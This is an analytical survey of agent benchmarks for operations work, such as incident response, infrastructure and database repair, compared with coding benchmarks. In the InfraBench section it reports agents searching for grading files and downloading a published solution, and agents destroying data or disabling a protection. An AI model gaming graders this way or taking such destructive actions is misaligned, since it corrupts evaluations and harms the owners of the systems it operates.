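Each attempt in Incident-Arena starts with a new cluster and covers a single incident. Operators have to keep a system running for months, and new faults arrive before they have dealt with the old ones, while their own earlier mistakes may remain. SRE-Marathon tests agents on a continuous stream of faults, and InfraBench checks what agents leave behind after a repair. DBA-Bench covers databases and, unlike SREGym and Incident-Arena, compares agents with human administrators on the same tasks.

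### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a live application for about 90 minutes. During the first hour a program injects around 60 faults, at a rate that rises fourfold, and for the next half hour it injects none. Each fault lasts four to 12 minutes, after which the program removes it, whether or not the agent has acted. About six faults are active at a time on average, with a peak of 10 or 11.

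Two of the three applications, Online Boutique and Train Ticket, also appear in Cloud-OpsBench. The third is Astronomy Shop, a demonstration shop with 20 services. It runs in two zones that imitate two sites on the same continent, so one zone can take over when part of the other fails.

The mix of faults follows a study of serious incidents at a large cloud service, which found that bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of them. For many of the faults, Tian and colleagues therefore write a new feature or tidy existing code, include a defect that the service's own tests miss, and deploy the change through the normal release process. In one example, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects everything that costs less than a dollar. The agent can roll back the change or write a corrected version, so some of these repairs involve coding.

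The benchmark calls the agent every two minutes and stops it after 110 seconds. Each call starts a new process, but the agent keeps a workspace of files between calls. Codex uses this workspace to resume one long conversation, while Claude Code starts afresh each time and reads notes it wrote earlier. Every agent can see the full alert history, but nobody tells it when a fault has begun or which alerts belong together.

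For each fault, the scorer checks three things in order. The agent must correlate the fault, which means reporting an incident that contains at least one of its alerts. It must locate the fault by naming the right service and the exact thing that is wrong there, such as a particular setting. And it must repair the fault while it is still active. If a, b and c are 1 for success at each of these stages and 0 for failure, then

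score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3,

where d is 1 if the agent ever attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four faults, and the agent handles one completely, correlates another and misses the other two. Its score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4, or about 33. An agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would score 67, so a respectable score is possible without any repairs.

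### What the agents managed

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of which use a language model. They tested each of those nine with both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows six of the ten methods. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Kimi K2.5 and the second for Luna.

| Method | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 77.5% / 65.6% | 49.1% / 31.3% | 1.7% / 1.7% | 41.3 / 31.3 |
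| Runbook (no model) | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct | 69.4% / 41.9% | 7.9% / 12.5% | 0.6% / 0% | 25.4 / 16.3 |
| RAG | 42.6% / 19.9% | 39.8% / 10.5% | 0% / 0% | 23.5 / 8.2 |
| Claude Code | 37.9% / 40.7% | 5.0% / 7.0% | 0% / 0% | 13.4 / 14.3 |
| Codex | 23.1% / 50.2% | 3.9% / 13.8% | 1.1% / 2.3% | 8.1 / 20.4 |

The two models did about equally well. Averaged over the nine methods, agents with Kimi K2.5 correlated 50% of faults, located 14% and repaired 0.6%. With Luna the figures were 49%, 12% and 0.6%. The abstract says that agents often correlate and locate faults, but this overstates how often they locate them, because 13 of the 18 combinations of method and model located fewer than 15%. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with Luna.

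Simple rules sorted floods of alerts better than these two models did. Runbook, a fixed table that matches each type of alert to an action, such as a rollback when errors rise, outscored every combination except Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5. Keep-agent also groups alerts by fixed rules, using the open-source alert manager Keep, then calls the model once to name causes and suggest repairs. RAG gives the model the same instructions and the same kind of telemetry but has it group the alerts itself. With Kimi K2.5, RAG scored 18 points lower than Keep-agent.

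The rules also have a weakness over a long run, because Keep-agent never closes an incident. If a service develops a second fault, the new alerts join the first fault's incident. The scorer matches each incident to at most one fault, so Keep-agent gets no credit for the second fault.

### Why they repaired so few faults

The repair column counts a repair even if the agent never located the fault, so neither the order of the stages nor the strict marking of locations explains the low repair rates. But the scorer ignores any repair that comes after the program has removed the fault, which can lower them. In one Astronomy Shop run, a service had a bad reference to its packaged program, and the remedy was a rollback. Claude Code identified the service, tried two configuration changes that didn't help and submitted a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the rollback at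 minute 52, but the program removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair had taken effect. In a real outage the fault would still have been there, and the rollback would probably have worked.

The calling interval makes the deadline tighter, because the agent gets only two to six calls during a fault that lasts four to 12 minutes. Most alerts fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, so the agent may have a single useful call for the shortest faults. This can be enough time. When the same kind of fault appeared in Online Boutique, Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began.

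To test performance under less pressure, Tian and colleagues ran ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, with Kimi K2.5 on shorter schedules of five or ten faults. Each fault stayed until the end of the run unless the agent repaired it. ReAct repaired 50% of the faults in the five-fault runs and 18.3% in the ten-fault runs, compared with 0.6% in the long runs. Its correlation rate changed much less, from 80% with five faults to 69.4% with ten. The short runs also used different fault sequences, a different cluster setup and a different calling interval, so comparing them with the long runs doesn't separate the effect of load from that of the deadline. They do show that the model can repair faults like these.

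Even without deadlines, ReAct often chose the wrong remedy. In the ten-fault runs, it acted on the right service but failed to repair it for 56% of faults, the most common outcome. In the long runs, 44 of its 46 actions were aimed at faults that it never repaired. Some agents hardly acted at all. ORBIT, which has the most elaborate memory of the ten methods, correlated 77% of faults but made no repairs. As faults accumulated, ReAct's incident reports rose from about four per call to 35, but it took few actions.

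Time pressure therefore probably explains why the repair rate was close to zero, but the agents also chose poor remedies, so the rate would have been far from perfect even with more time. It is unclear how much of this would apply to a leading model, because Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models to keep each run under $8. On SREGym, Stratus did only half as well with Kimi K2.5 as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is itself no longer a leading model. There are also no human scores for comparison, and a person might also fail to keep up with 60 faults in an hour, a rate chosen to put agents under stress.

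The rankings are also uncertain because each combination has only one long run per application. ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three different fault sequences for Astronomy Shop. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) found that small samples in its own experiments had overstated effects about threefold. Those experiments tested whether an agent improves when it can consult reports of similar past incidents, one possible benefit of a lasting memory. The agent's average score rose by 3.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

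Tian and colleagues also compared the number of failed or slow user requests with the number in a run without an agent. With Kimi K2.5, four methods led to between 24% and 51% more of these requests than the run without an agent. With Luna, the same four led to fewer. Some of these differences must be noise, because ORBIT appeared to reduce the number by 7% with Kimi K2.5 although it never touched the system.

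### Work left over after a repair

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, give agents one job at a time but examine the result for longer. They drew on interviews with staff at university computing centres, and the 12 tasks cover four layers of a computer system:

| Layer | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | Restore power to a machine through its remote controls |
| Local systems | 1 | Repair a misconfigured network connection |
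| Distributed systems | 7 | Set up Ceph, a storage system that spans several machines |
| User applications | 3 | Recover a database from its log of recent changes |

Some of the tasks run on physical machines because a container can't simulate jobs like turning the power back on. The agent has full administrative rights and usually gets 30 minutes per task.

The design covers a system's deployment, live operation, maintenance and shutdown. The verifier can check the system as soon as the agent stops, under sustained load, after a restart, and when someone takes the system out of service. Not every task has every check. So far the tasks are mostly repairs, and only the Ceph setup task has deployment as its main purpose. Gao and colleagues call the 12 existing tasks "seed tasks" and plan to expand to between 40 and 60. The additions will include incidents after which the agent has to redesign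 part of the system, because restoring its old state would let the failure happen again.

For most tasks, an attempt earns partial credit for the checks it passes. Each check's weight is (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the share of all attempts that passed it, so a check that every attempt passes counts one eleventh as much as one that no attempt passes. An attempt that passes seven of eight checks can score as little as 0.53 if it misses the hardest.

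Gao and colleagues tested 18 model-harness pairs, with three attempts at each task. They included no OpenAI models. The table shows the five highest-scoring pairs and the lowest.

| Model and harness | Average score | Perfect attempts | Tasks with at least one perfect attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 89.2% | 77.8% | 10 of 12 |
| Grok 4.5, Cursor CLI | 84.3% | 75.0% | 10 of 12 |
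| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 83.1% | 72.2% | 9 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Qoder CLI | 81.4% | 69.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 80.2% | 63.9% | 9 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenCode | 45.5% | 36.1% | 6 of 12 |

Fable 5 averaged 89.2% but left something undone in eight of its 36 attempts. Six of those eight were on Pelican and Slurm, the only two tasks with checks on cleanup. On the other ten tasks, it was perfect in 28 of 30 attempts, or 93%. Much of the gap between its average score and its share of perfect attempts therefore comes from unfinished cleanup.

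The pattern is similar across all 18 pairs. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on cleanup. The categories come from different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

One example of a cleanup failure comes from a task involving Pelican, a system for sharing research data between institutions. The task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where staff had rebuilt a host and its new identity no longer matched the registry that other machines use to decide which hosts to trust. Some agents saw that the registry listed the host as approved and looked no further. Others corrected the identity but cut off a neighbouring machine. The best of the other attempts restored the service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Only one of the 54 attempts,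 by Grok 4.5, closed the incident. Gao and colleagues hide the grading criteria from the agents, so some agents may not have known that the marker mattered. A new employee might make the same mistake, and adding a line to the instructions might prevent it.

The agents' mistakes on the database recovery task are harder to excuse. SQLite, a small database program, keeps recent changes in a separate log before merging them into the main file. Opening the damaged database can trigger a merge that discards the pages needed to recover it. Of the 18 pairs, 13 made this mistake or a similar one at least once. An operator has to consider whether inspecting a system will change it, a risk that a coding agent doesn't face when reading source files. The scores on this task may also be too high, because the agents searched for the grading files in several attempts, and one pair downloaded the published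 solution twice. Gao and colleagues reported this but did not adjust the scores.

### How errors accumulate

An agent that works on a system for weeks takes far more actions than one that handles a single incident. If each action succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all n actions succeed is pⁿ.

| Success per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
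| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same arithmetic applies to whole jobs. Fable 5 completed 77.8% of jobs perfectly on InfraBench, and an agent with that success rate would have about an 8% chance of completing ten in a row perfectly. On the tasks without cleanup checks, Fable 5's rate was 93%, which would give it about a 50% chance.

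Harmful actions accumulate in the same way, even when they are very rare. An AI judge reviewed logs from InfraBench containing 16,511 commands, and five of the commands that it flagged had destroyed data or switched off a protection. One agent, for example, deleted a live copy of the data in the database that it was supposed to be repairing. That is one harmful command in about 3,300. At this rate, an agent that issued 1,000 commands would have a 26% chance of at least one:

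1 − (1 − 5/16,511)^1,000 ≈ 0.26.

This is only an illustration, because the rate combines strong and weak models, the review may have missed some commands, and the flagged commands were concentrated in a few attempts, so they were not independent.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If an agent gets 99% of its actions right and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, its effective success rate is 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 actions with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to 90%. A coding agent can use a test suite to find its errors. Odmark and colleagues argue that operations agents have nothing equivalent, because methods such as releasing a change to a small group of users reveal a problem only after it has begun. If they are right, agents that make equally few mistakes in both kinds of work would still be less dependable in operations over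 a long period, which would be a reason to expect operations to be automated later than coding.

The harm from an uncorrected error depends on whether someone can undo it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on jobs with hidden dangers, such as clearing out a test database that sits beside the live one, across nine data systems with their standard settings. On Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, no trial caused a permanent loss of protected data. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials did, though the experimenters had cleared the MySQL log that might otherwise have allowed a recovery, and many of the losses across all the systems were only of a backup copy. Loss rates varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%, as between systems. A company can therefore limit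 how errors accumulate by choosing settings that make them reversible, without waiting for better models.

Someone also has to know about a mistake to undo it. After doing damage, agents failed to give a usable report at least a fifth of the time, usually because they had run out of turns. An agent that returns to a system every two minutes, as in SRE-Marathon, would then start its next call with no record of the damage.

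### Human administrators and database agents

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the human baseline. It has 106 scenarios in which something is wrong with a running PostgreSQL database. The database is busy with other work, and the agent can read its logs and thousands of series of measurements. Before each attempt, the benchmark restores a saved copy of the system and checks that the scenario is in place.

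The automated side consists of six systems built on general-purpose models and two specialised database agents that use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each attempted all 106 scenarios once, for a total of 848 attempts. They diagnosed the fault in 32.7% of attempts, restored the database in 19.6%, and achieved a "Safe Pass" in 12.4%. The best of the eight achieved a Safe Pass in 19 scenarios (17.9%), while the human administrators achieved one in 99 (93.4%).

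A Safe Pass requires the agent to eliminate the fault, or measurably restore the database's health, without breaking the safety constraints. These include limits on scope, since Kaya and colleagues took some of the mistakes in their study from DBA-Bench's list of scope violations. If every Safe Pass is among the 19.6% of attempts that restored the database, about 37% of those repairs broke a safety constraint. Agents in Incident-Arena also often restored a service but failed another requirement.

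The automated systems had Safe Pass rates of 19.6% on the scenarios labelled Easy and 7.6% on those labelled Hard, so even on the Easy ones they were far behind the overall human rate. That gap is much too large to be due to chance in single attempts, because with 106 scenarios the margin of error on the best agent's 17.9% is about seven percentage points either way.

The human result shows that people can solve nearly all the scenarios within the safety rules. Faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 made agents look worse than they were, but widespread faults of that kind here would have stopped the administrators too. However, the abstract describes the human side only as a "Human DBA reference", which could mean one expert or a team, with or without a time limit, and with or without previous experience of the test system. If the administrators had all day and the agents had half an hour, the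 gap would look larger than it is. The gap alone also can't show that operations lags behind coding, because that would require a similar comparison between agents and programmers.

The scores are also out of date. Chen and colleagues published them in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two leading models on Incident-Arena. A later paper describes the benchmark as having 241 cases on two database systems, so the benchmark may have changed since then.

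That paper, *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), does test a current model on similar work. It has 454 test cases on PostgreSQL and MySQL, some reconstructed from real incidents at a company. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra in a ReAct loop, scored 56.24, and most of the others scored below 45. The scores combine how well the database performs after the repair with a model's marks for the agent's written report. They are not pass rates, so they can't be compared with the 93.4% for human administrators. Zhao and colleagues also selected cases that an earlier agent had found difficult. Even so, the results suggest that current models still have considerable trouble with database repairs.

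DiagDBench also includes 6,940 training cases, each with its own working database that an agent can examine and repair. According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier collections had at most a few hundred live cases. Clark and colleagues similarly plan to use SREGym to train agents.

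## DevOps-Gym and the measured gap between code and operations

DBA-Bench has no coding tasks to compare with its database repairs. A fair comparison of coding and operations would give the same agents both kinds of work and grade both equally strictly. Two benchmarks from January 2026 come close. DevOps-Gym covers four stages of a development cycle, and APEX-SWE scores two kinds of engineering work separately.

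### Four stages of one cycle

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected about 700 tasks for *DevOps-Gym* from more than 30 open-source Java and Go projects. They report the average human working time for each stage, but not how they measured it.

| Stage | Tasks | What the agent has to produce | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and configuration | 54 | A patch that repairs a broken build, or new configuration files | 53 min |
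| Monitoring | 34 | The name of the problem in a running program | 21 min |
| Issue repair | 310 | A patch that fixes a reported bug | 35 min |
| Test writing | 310 | A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code | 45 min |

(Another count in the paper gives 48 build tasks and 30 monitoring tasks, but the pass rates fit the numbers above.)

In a monitoring task, the agent watches a program with standard tools that list processes, memory and open files, but it can't see the source code. In one example, a file server keeps a copy of every large download in memory and never releases it, so memory use grows only when users request big files. The problem appears within 5 to 15 minutes, and the agent writes its diagnosis in a single line. In some tasks the program is healthy, and the agent has to recognise that.

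If we count a task as operations only when its verifier examines a running system, the build stage is mostly coding, because the agent produces text and the build either works or doesn't. Monitoring is the only stage that is clearly operations, and it covers diagnosis but not repair. The clearest comparison between operations and coding in DevOps-Gym is therefore between monitoring and issue repair.

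### What the agents scored

| Harness and model | Build | Monitoring | Issue repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.9% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.6% | 14.7% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Aider, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 0% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 24.1% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
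| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 20.4% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.1% | 0% | 14.2% | 3.2% |

Seven of the eight combinations did worse on monitoring than on issue repair. The average was 8% for monitoring and 14% for issue repair. For the best agent, Claude Code, the difference was only three points. It succeeded on seven of 34 monitoring tasks, so its true monitoring success rate could be from about 10% to 37%.

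Even those seven successes may be partly due to luck. The instructions list five types of problem, so an agent that chose at random would get a fifth of the tasks right, or a sixth if "no problem" counts as another option. Claude Code did about as well as random guessing, and the others did worse.

Six of the eight combinations scored higher on build and configuration than on issue repair, and Claude Code passed more than half of the build tasks, although the abstract describes agents as still unable to handle this stage. Claude Code was weaker at setting up something new, such as moving a project from Maven to Gradle, a different build tool. It passed only six of 18 such tasks, but about 60% of the rest.

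These results are old, since all the models in the table date from 2025. So does GPT-5-mini, which attempted only a separate set of 14 tasks that chain the four stages together. In these tasks, the agent repairs the build, finds a problem in the running program, fixes the code and writes a test. Neither GPT-5-mini nor Claude Sonnet 4 completed all four stages of any task. In their 28 attempts, the build worked 19 times, the diagnosis was right eight times, the code repair worked four times and the test was valid three times. Tang and colleagues emphasise the monitoring failures, but the agents succeeded even less often at the coding stages that followed. Three of the four successful code repairs came after a wrong diagnosis, because different performance problems can have similar causes in the code.

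### Why monitoring went badly

Tang and colleagues sorted the monitoring failures into four types. In 37% of them, the agent took a single reading instead of watching the program over time. In 26%, it answered before it finished investigating, and in another 26% it collected the right measurements but misread them or didn't analyse them. In the remaining 11%, it took readings 10 to 60 seconds apart and so missed short spikes.

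One agent recorded processor use, memory and open files in three separate logs. It then read the processor log, which was so long that the agent ran out of room in its context (the text the model can take in at once), so the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. From that summary, the agent concluded that the processor was the problem, without ever opening the other two logs.

Failures like these seem easier to fix than a lack of technical knowledge. For example, a harness could sample the measurements and report only the changes. But someone has to build and test that harness, and until then an agent can repair code competently and still miss a slow memory leak.

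### APEX-SWE and its two kinds of task

APEX-SWE comes from Mercor, which hires professionals to write tests and training data for AI models, and Cognition, which makes the Devin agents. It has 100 tasks of each type (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026).

In an Integration task, the agent makes several running services work together. It might look up finished jobs in a project tracker, build a report and upload it to cloud storage. Tests then query the services to check the result. In an Observability task, the agent gets a user's complaint, a set of logs and the developers' chat. The logs contain 10 to 20 lines of symptoms that engineers have hidden among 500 to 1,000 normal lines. The agent has to find the cause and patch the code, and a test suite checks the patch.

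Observability is a code task because its product is a patch, although it begins with the kind of diagnosis an operator does. Integration is closer to deployment because its tests check running services. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how much harder it is to trace a fault than to build something, which is only part of the difference between operations and coding.

At first, the models did much worse on Observability than on Integration. The 11 models in the paper averaged 19% on Observability and 37% on Integration, and only DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher on Observability than on Integration. The programming language made about as much difference, with the models averaging 27% on Observability tasks in Python and 10% on those in Java.

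How a model read the logs also mattered. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5's first search returned 15,729 characters, so it narrowed the search twice, cutting the results to 2,354 and then 264 characters, and found the error. In the same task, DeepSeek V3.2 made one broad search, ignored a warning that the output was incomplete, and patched files without seeing the rest. Kottamasu and colleagues attribute 38% of Observability failures to poor handling of such output. On Integration, the most common cause of failure (52%) was that the agent didn't check its work properly.

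Mercor has since tested many newer models. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the March scores. The June scores come from Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* (2026), which does not give separate figures for the two types for the overall leader, Claude Fable 5. The last row comes from Mercor's leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, which includes Fable 5.1, released in September.

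| Leaderboard | Best on Integration | Best on Observability |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50.7% (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4) | 33.3% (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| June 2026, without Fable 5 | 52.7% (GPT-5.5) | 43.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| After Fable 5.1's release | 68.1% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 63.5% (Claude Opus 5) |

The gap between the best Integration and Observability scores fell from 17 points to less than five, but how far diagnosis trails building varies widely by model. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that Opus 5 scored 64.0% on Integration and 63.5% on Observability, while Grok 4.5 scored 65.0% and 37.3%.

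Some of the narrowing may come from changes in how the test was run or graded. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, published at the model's release, gives Opus 5 an overall score of 54.7% and ranks it first on Integration. If Grok 4.5's 65.0% was still the Integration score to beat, Opus 5 scored at most about 44% on Observability. Its later Observability score was almost 20 points higher, though the model was the same. A higher reasoning setting or different grading could explain the increase. In the paper, only the tests count towards the leaderboard, whereas Mercor's site describes grading by expert-written criteria and an AI judge.

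### Benchmarks that select for failure

Most operations benchmarks have no coding tasks, so their scores can only be compared with those of a separate coding benchmark. This comparison is unreliable because benchmark authors choose tasks that current models fail, as the Terminal-Bench team did.

Suppose an agent can do 80% of ordinary coding jobs and 80% of ordinary operations jobs. One team builds a coding benchmark by picking 100 jobs at random, and the agent scores 80%. Another team starts with 100 operations jobs and throws out 60 of the 80 that the agent can do, because they are too easy. The agent passes 20 of the remaining 40 and scores 50%, a 30-point gap that comes entirely from how the second team selected its jobs.

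The history of coding benchmarks shows how large this effect can be. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects. Early in 2026 the leading models clustered around 80%, and OpenAI declared the benchmark contaminated because models could reproduce the original patches word for word from a task's ID, as Kottamasu and colleagues recount. Researchers had by then begun to build harder tests. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a results page from November 2026, has scores for Claude Opus 5.5 on five coding benchmarks:

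| Benchmark | What the agent does | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in Python projects | 98.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Fixes reported bugs in nine languages | 95.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Makes large, original changes to existing projects | 72.3% |
| FrontierCode | Writes patches that a project's maintainers would accept | 54.6% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuilds whole programs from their documentation | 20.0% |

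One model scores from 20% to 98% on coding, depending on which tasks are chosen, and its 54.0% on Incident-Arena falls well inside that range. Operations looks far behind coding if Incident-Arena is compared with SWE-bench Verified, and far ahead if it is compared with ProgramBench.

OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.4% on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard but repaired only 23.9% of the issues in DevOps-Gym. This drop of about 47 points is within issue repair alone, and it is much larger than the gap between issue repair and monitoring. Tang and colleagues think that models know Python better than Java and Go, and that they may have seen solutions to SWE-bench Verified in training. To limit such exposure in their own tasks, they gave models the beginning of code snippets from each candidate project and excluded projects where the models too often reproduced the rest.

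To test for memorised solutions in another way, Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 fell from 88.5% on the original tasks to 63.3% on the new ones, and Opus 5 from 93.5% to 82.0%, while the scores of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra hardly changed. If the new tasks were simply harder, all four models' scores should have dropped, so familiarity with the public tasks probably explains at least some of the difference. Newer operations benchmarks have had less time to leak into training data, and this alone could make agents look worse at operations than at coding.

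### Matching tasks by human working time

One remedy is to compare tasks that take a skilled person the same amount of time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced this method in March 2025. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The first step is to time people. *Think Fast* (2026) describes how METR did this for its largest set of tasks, HCAST. In 563 attempts, 140 skilled people worked in the same environment as the agents. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or the task author's forecast if nobody succeeded. METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve:

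P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h/t))),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's data, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then pass 65% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't depend directly on how many hard tasks the authors included, because the curve takes the length of each task into account.

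METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, none of which covers operations. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast, so agents were roughly two years behind on these tasks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

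When two kinds of work improve at the same rate, a ratio of horizons converts directly into a lag:

lag = D × log₂(h_code / h_ops),

where D is the doubling time. For computer use, a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. At four months each, that makes 23 months, which agrees with METR's two years.

Nobody seems to have published such a figure for operations. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and again found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are still mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons probably vary greatly between fields. SREGym and Incident-Arena don't include human completion times either.

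DevOps-Gym's averages allow a rough attempt. METR has a simplified method for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, in which it assumes a β of 0.6. If every task took the average time for its stage, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 would have these horizons:

| Stage | Human time | Pass rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and configuration | 53 min | 51.9% | 58 min |
| Issue repair | 35 min | 23.9% | 9 min |
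| Test writing | 45 min | 13.9% | 5 min |
| Monitoring | 21 min | 20.6% | 4 min |

Monitoring is about one doubling of the time horizon behind issue repair, or four months at the pace METR found in 2025. But METR corrects for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. If an agent could get a fifth of the monitoring tasks right by guessing, that correction would shrink the monitoring horizon to about four seconds and increase the lag to more than two years. With only 34 tasks, this calculation can't distinguish a short lag from a very long one. It does show that the raw scores are misleading, because they are almost equal for monitoring and issue repair even though humans need less time for the monitoring tasks.

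Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The problems in the monitoring tasks take 5 to 15 minutes to appear, so a person probably spends much of the 21 minutes waiting. Epoch AI points to a set of simple computer tasks that people finish in a median of 112 seconds, on which the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By contrast, GPT-5.5 passed 73.1% of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, which the company estimated would take a person a median of 20 hours, according to Towards AI's *TAI #202*.

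The samples can also be small. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of METR's original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. An operations benchmark with 20 tasks, such as Incident-Arena, would face the same objection even if it had human completion times for every task.

### Comparing rates of improvement

The other remedy is to compare how fast scores rise rather than how high they are. Benchmark designers choose the initial difficulty, but they have less influence over how quickly scores improve after release.

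APEX-SWE is the best source for this because the same company tests both types of task. Between March and the leaderboard with Fable 5.1, the best Integration score rose by 17 points and the best Observability score by 30. Points are easier to gain in the middle of the scale than near the top, so comparing odds, the ratio of passes to failures, is safer. The odds about doubled on Integration, from 1.03 to 2.13, and grew about 3.5-fold on Observability, from 0.50 to 1.74. By either measure, diagnosis was catching up, unless the change in Opus 5's score reflects a change in the test.

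Progress on diagnosis looks less favourable on ITBench-AA, where the best score rose by only about nine points in six months. METR also warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, and that tasks that are cheap to run and grade are easy to train on. That may favour coding for now, because a live cluster costs more to run than a test suite.

### One lag estimate, and how far it moves

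To estimate the lag, we use 50% as the level and date each result by the release of the oldest model known to have reached it.

For coding, one candidate is SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 52%, with a date of 24 November 2025. For operations, SREGym is a reasonable choice because the agent both diagnoses and repairs a live fault. The oldest model to pass 50% there is Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February 2026, which got both right in 54.8% of attempts in Stratus without noise. Therefore

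lag(50%) = 17 February 2026 − 24 November 2025 = 85 days,

or a little under three months.

Both dates are uncertain. Clark and colleagues tested only three models, and an older model they didn't test might also have passed 50%, which would shorten the lag. With noise, Sonnet 4.6 fell to 39.6% in Stratus, though it stayed above 50% in Claude Code. Kimi K2.5, the one model with scores on both benchmarks, reached 50.7% on SWE-Bench Pro in January 2026 but only 27.4% on SREGym, where it ran in the Stratus harness. This supports the idea that operations ability came later than coding ability, at least for these two sets of tasks.

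Changing the benchmarks has a much larger effect. The next table uses Incident-Arena as an alternative benchmark for operations. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the oldest of the tested models to pass 50% on it. For coding, the table adds SWE-bench Verified, FrontierCode and ProgramBench. Claude Sonnet 4 had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by May 2025. On FrontierCode, Fable 5 (June 2026) is the oldest of the five leaders. No model had come close to 50% on ProgramBench by late November. A negative number means that agents reached 50% on operations first.

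| Code benchmark | Lag to SREGym | Lag to Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 9 months | 15 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 3 months | 9 months |
| FrontierCode | −4 months | 3 months |
| ProgramBench | below −9 months | below −2 months |

The estimates range from operations lagging coding by 15 months to leading it by more than nine, and they depend more on the choice of coding benchmark than on the choice of operations benchmark. Operations lags by about a year if coding means fixing reported bugs, but is ahead if coding means writing whole programs. A harder operations benchmark makes operations look further behind. On SRE-Marathon, for example, Tian and colleagues found that no agent reached 50 out of 100, though they used cheaper models.

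Comparing the two halves of APEX-SWE avoids some of these problems, because they share a harness and a tester. Opus 4.5 already scored 50.7% on Integration, while the best Observability score before Fable 5 was 43.3%. Fable 5 scored 65.5% overall in June 2026, so it must have passed 50% on Observability unless it scored above 81% on Integration, which no model on the later leaderboard did. That puts the lag at six to seven months, the time between the two models' releases. Fable 5's overall score fell to 54.8% after a re-release, according to Mercor's *Model releases*, but it still scored 54.2% on Observability on the leaderboard that includes Fable 5.1. This is probably the most reliable of the estimates, but it measures the delay between building connected systems and tracing faults in code, and leaves out the risk of changing a system that people are using.

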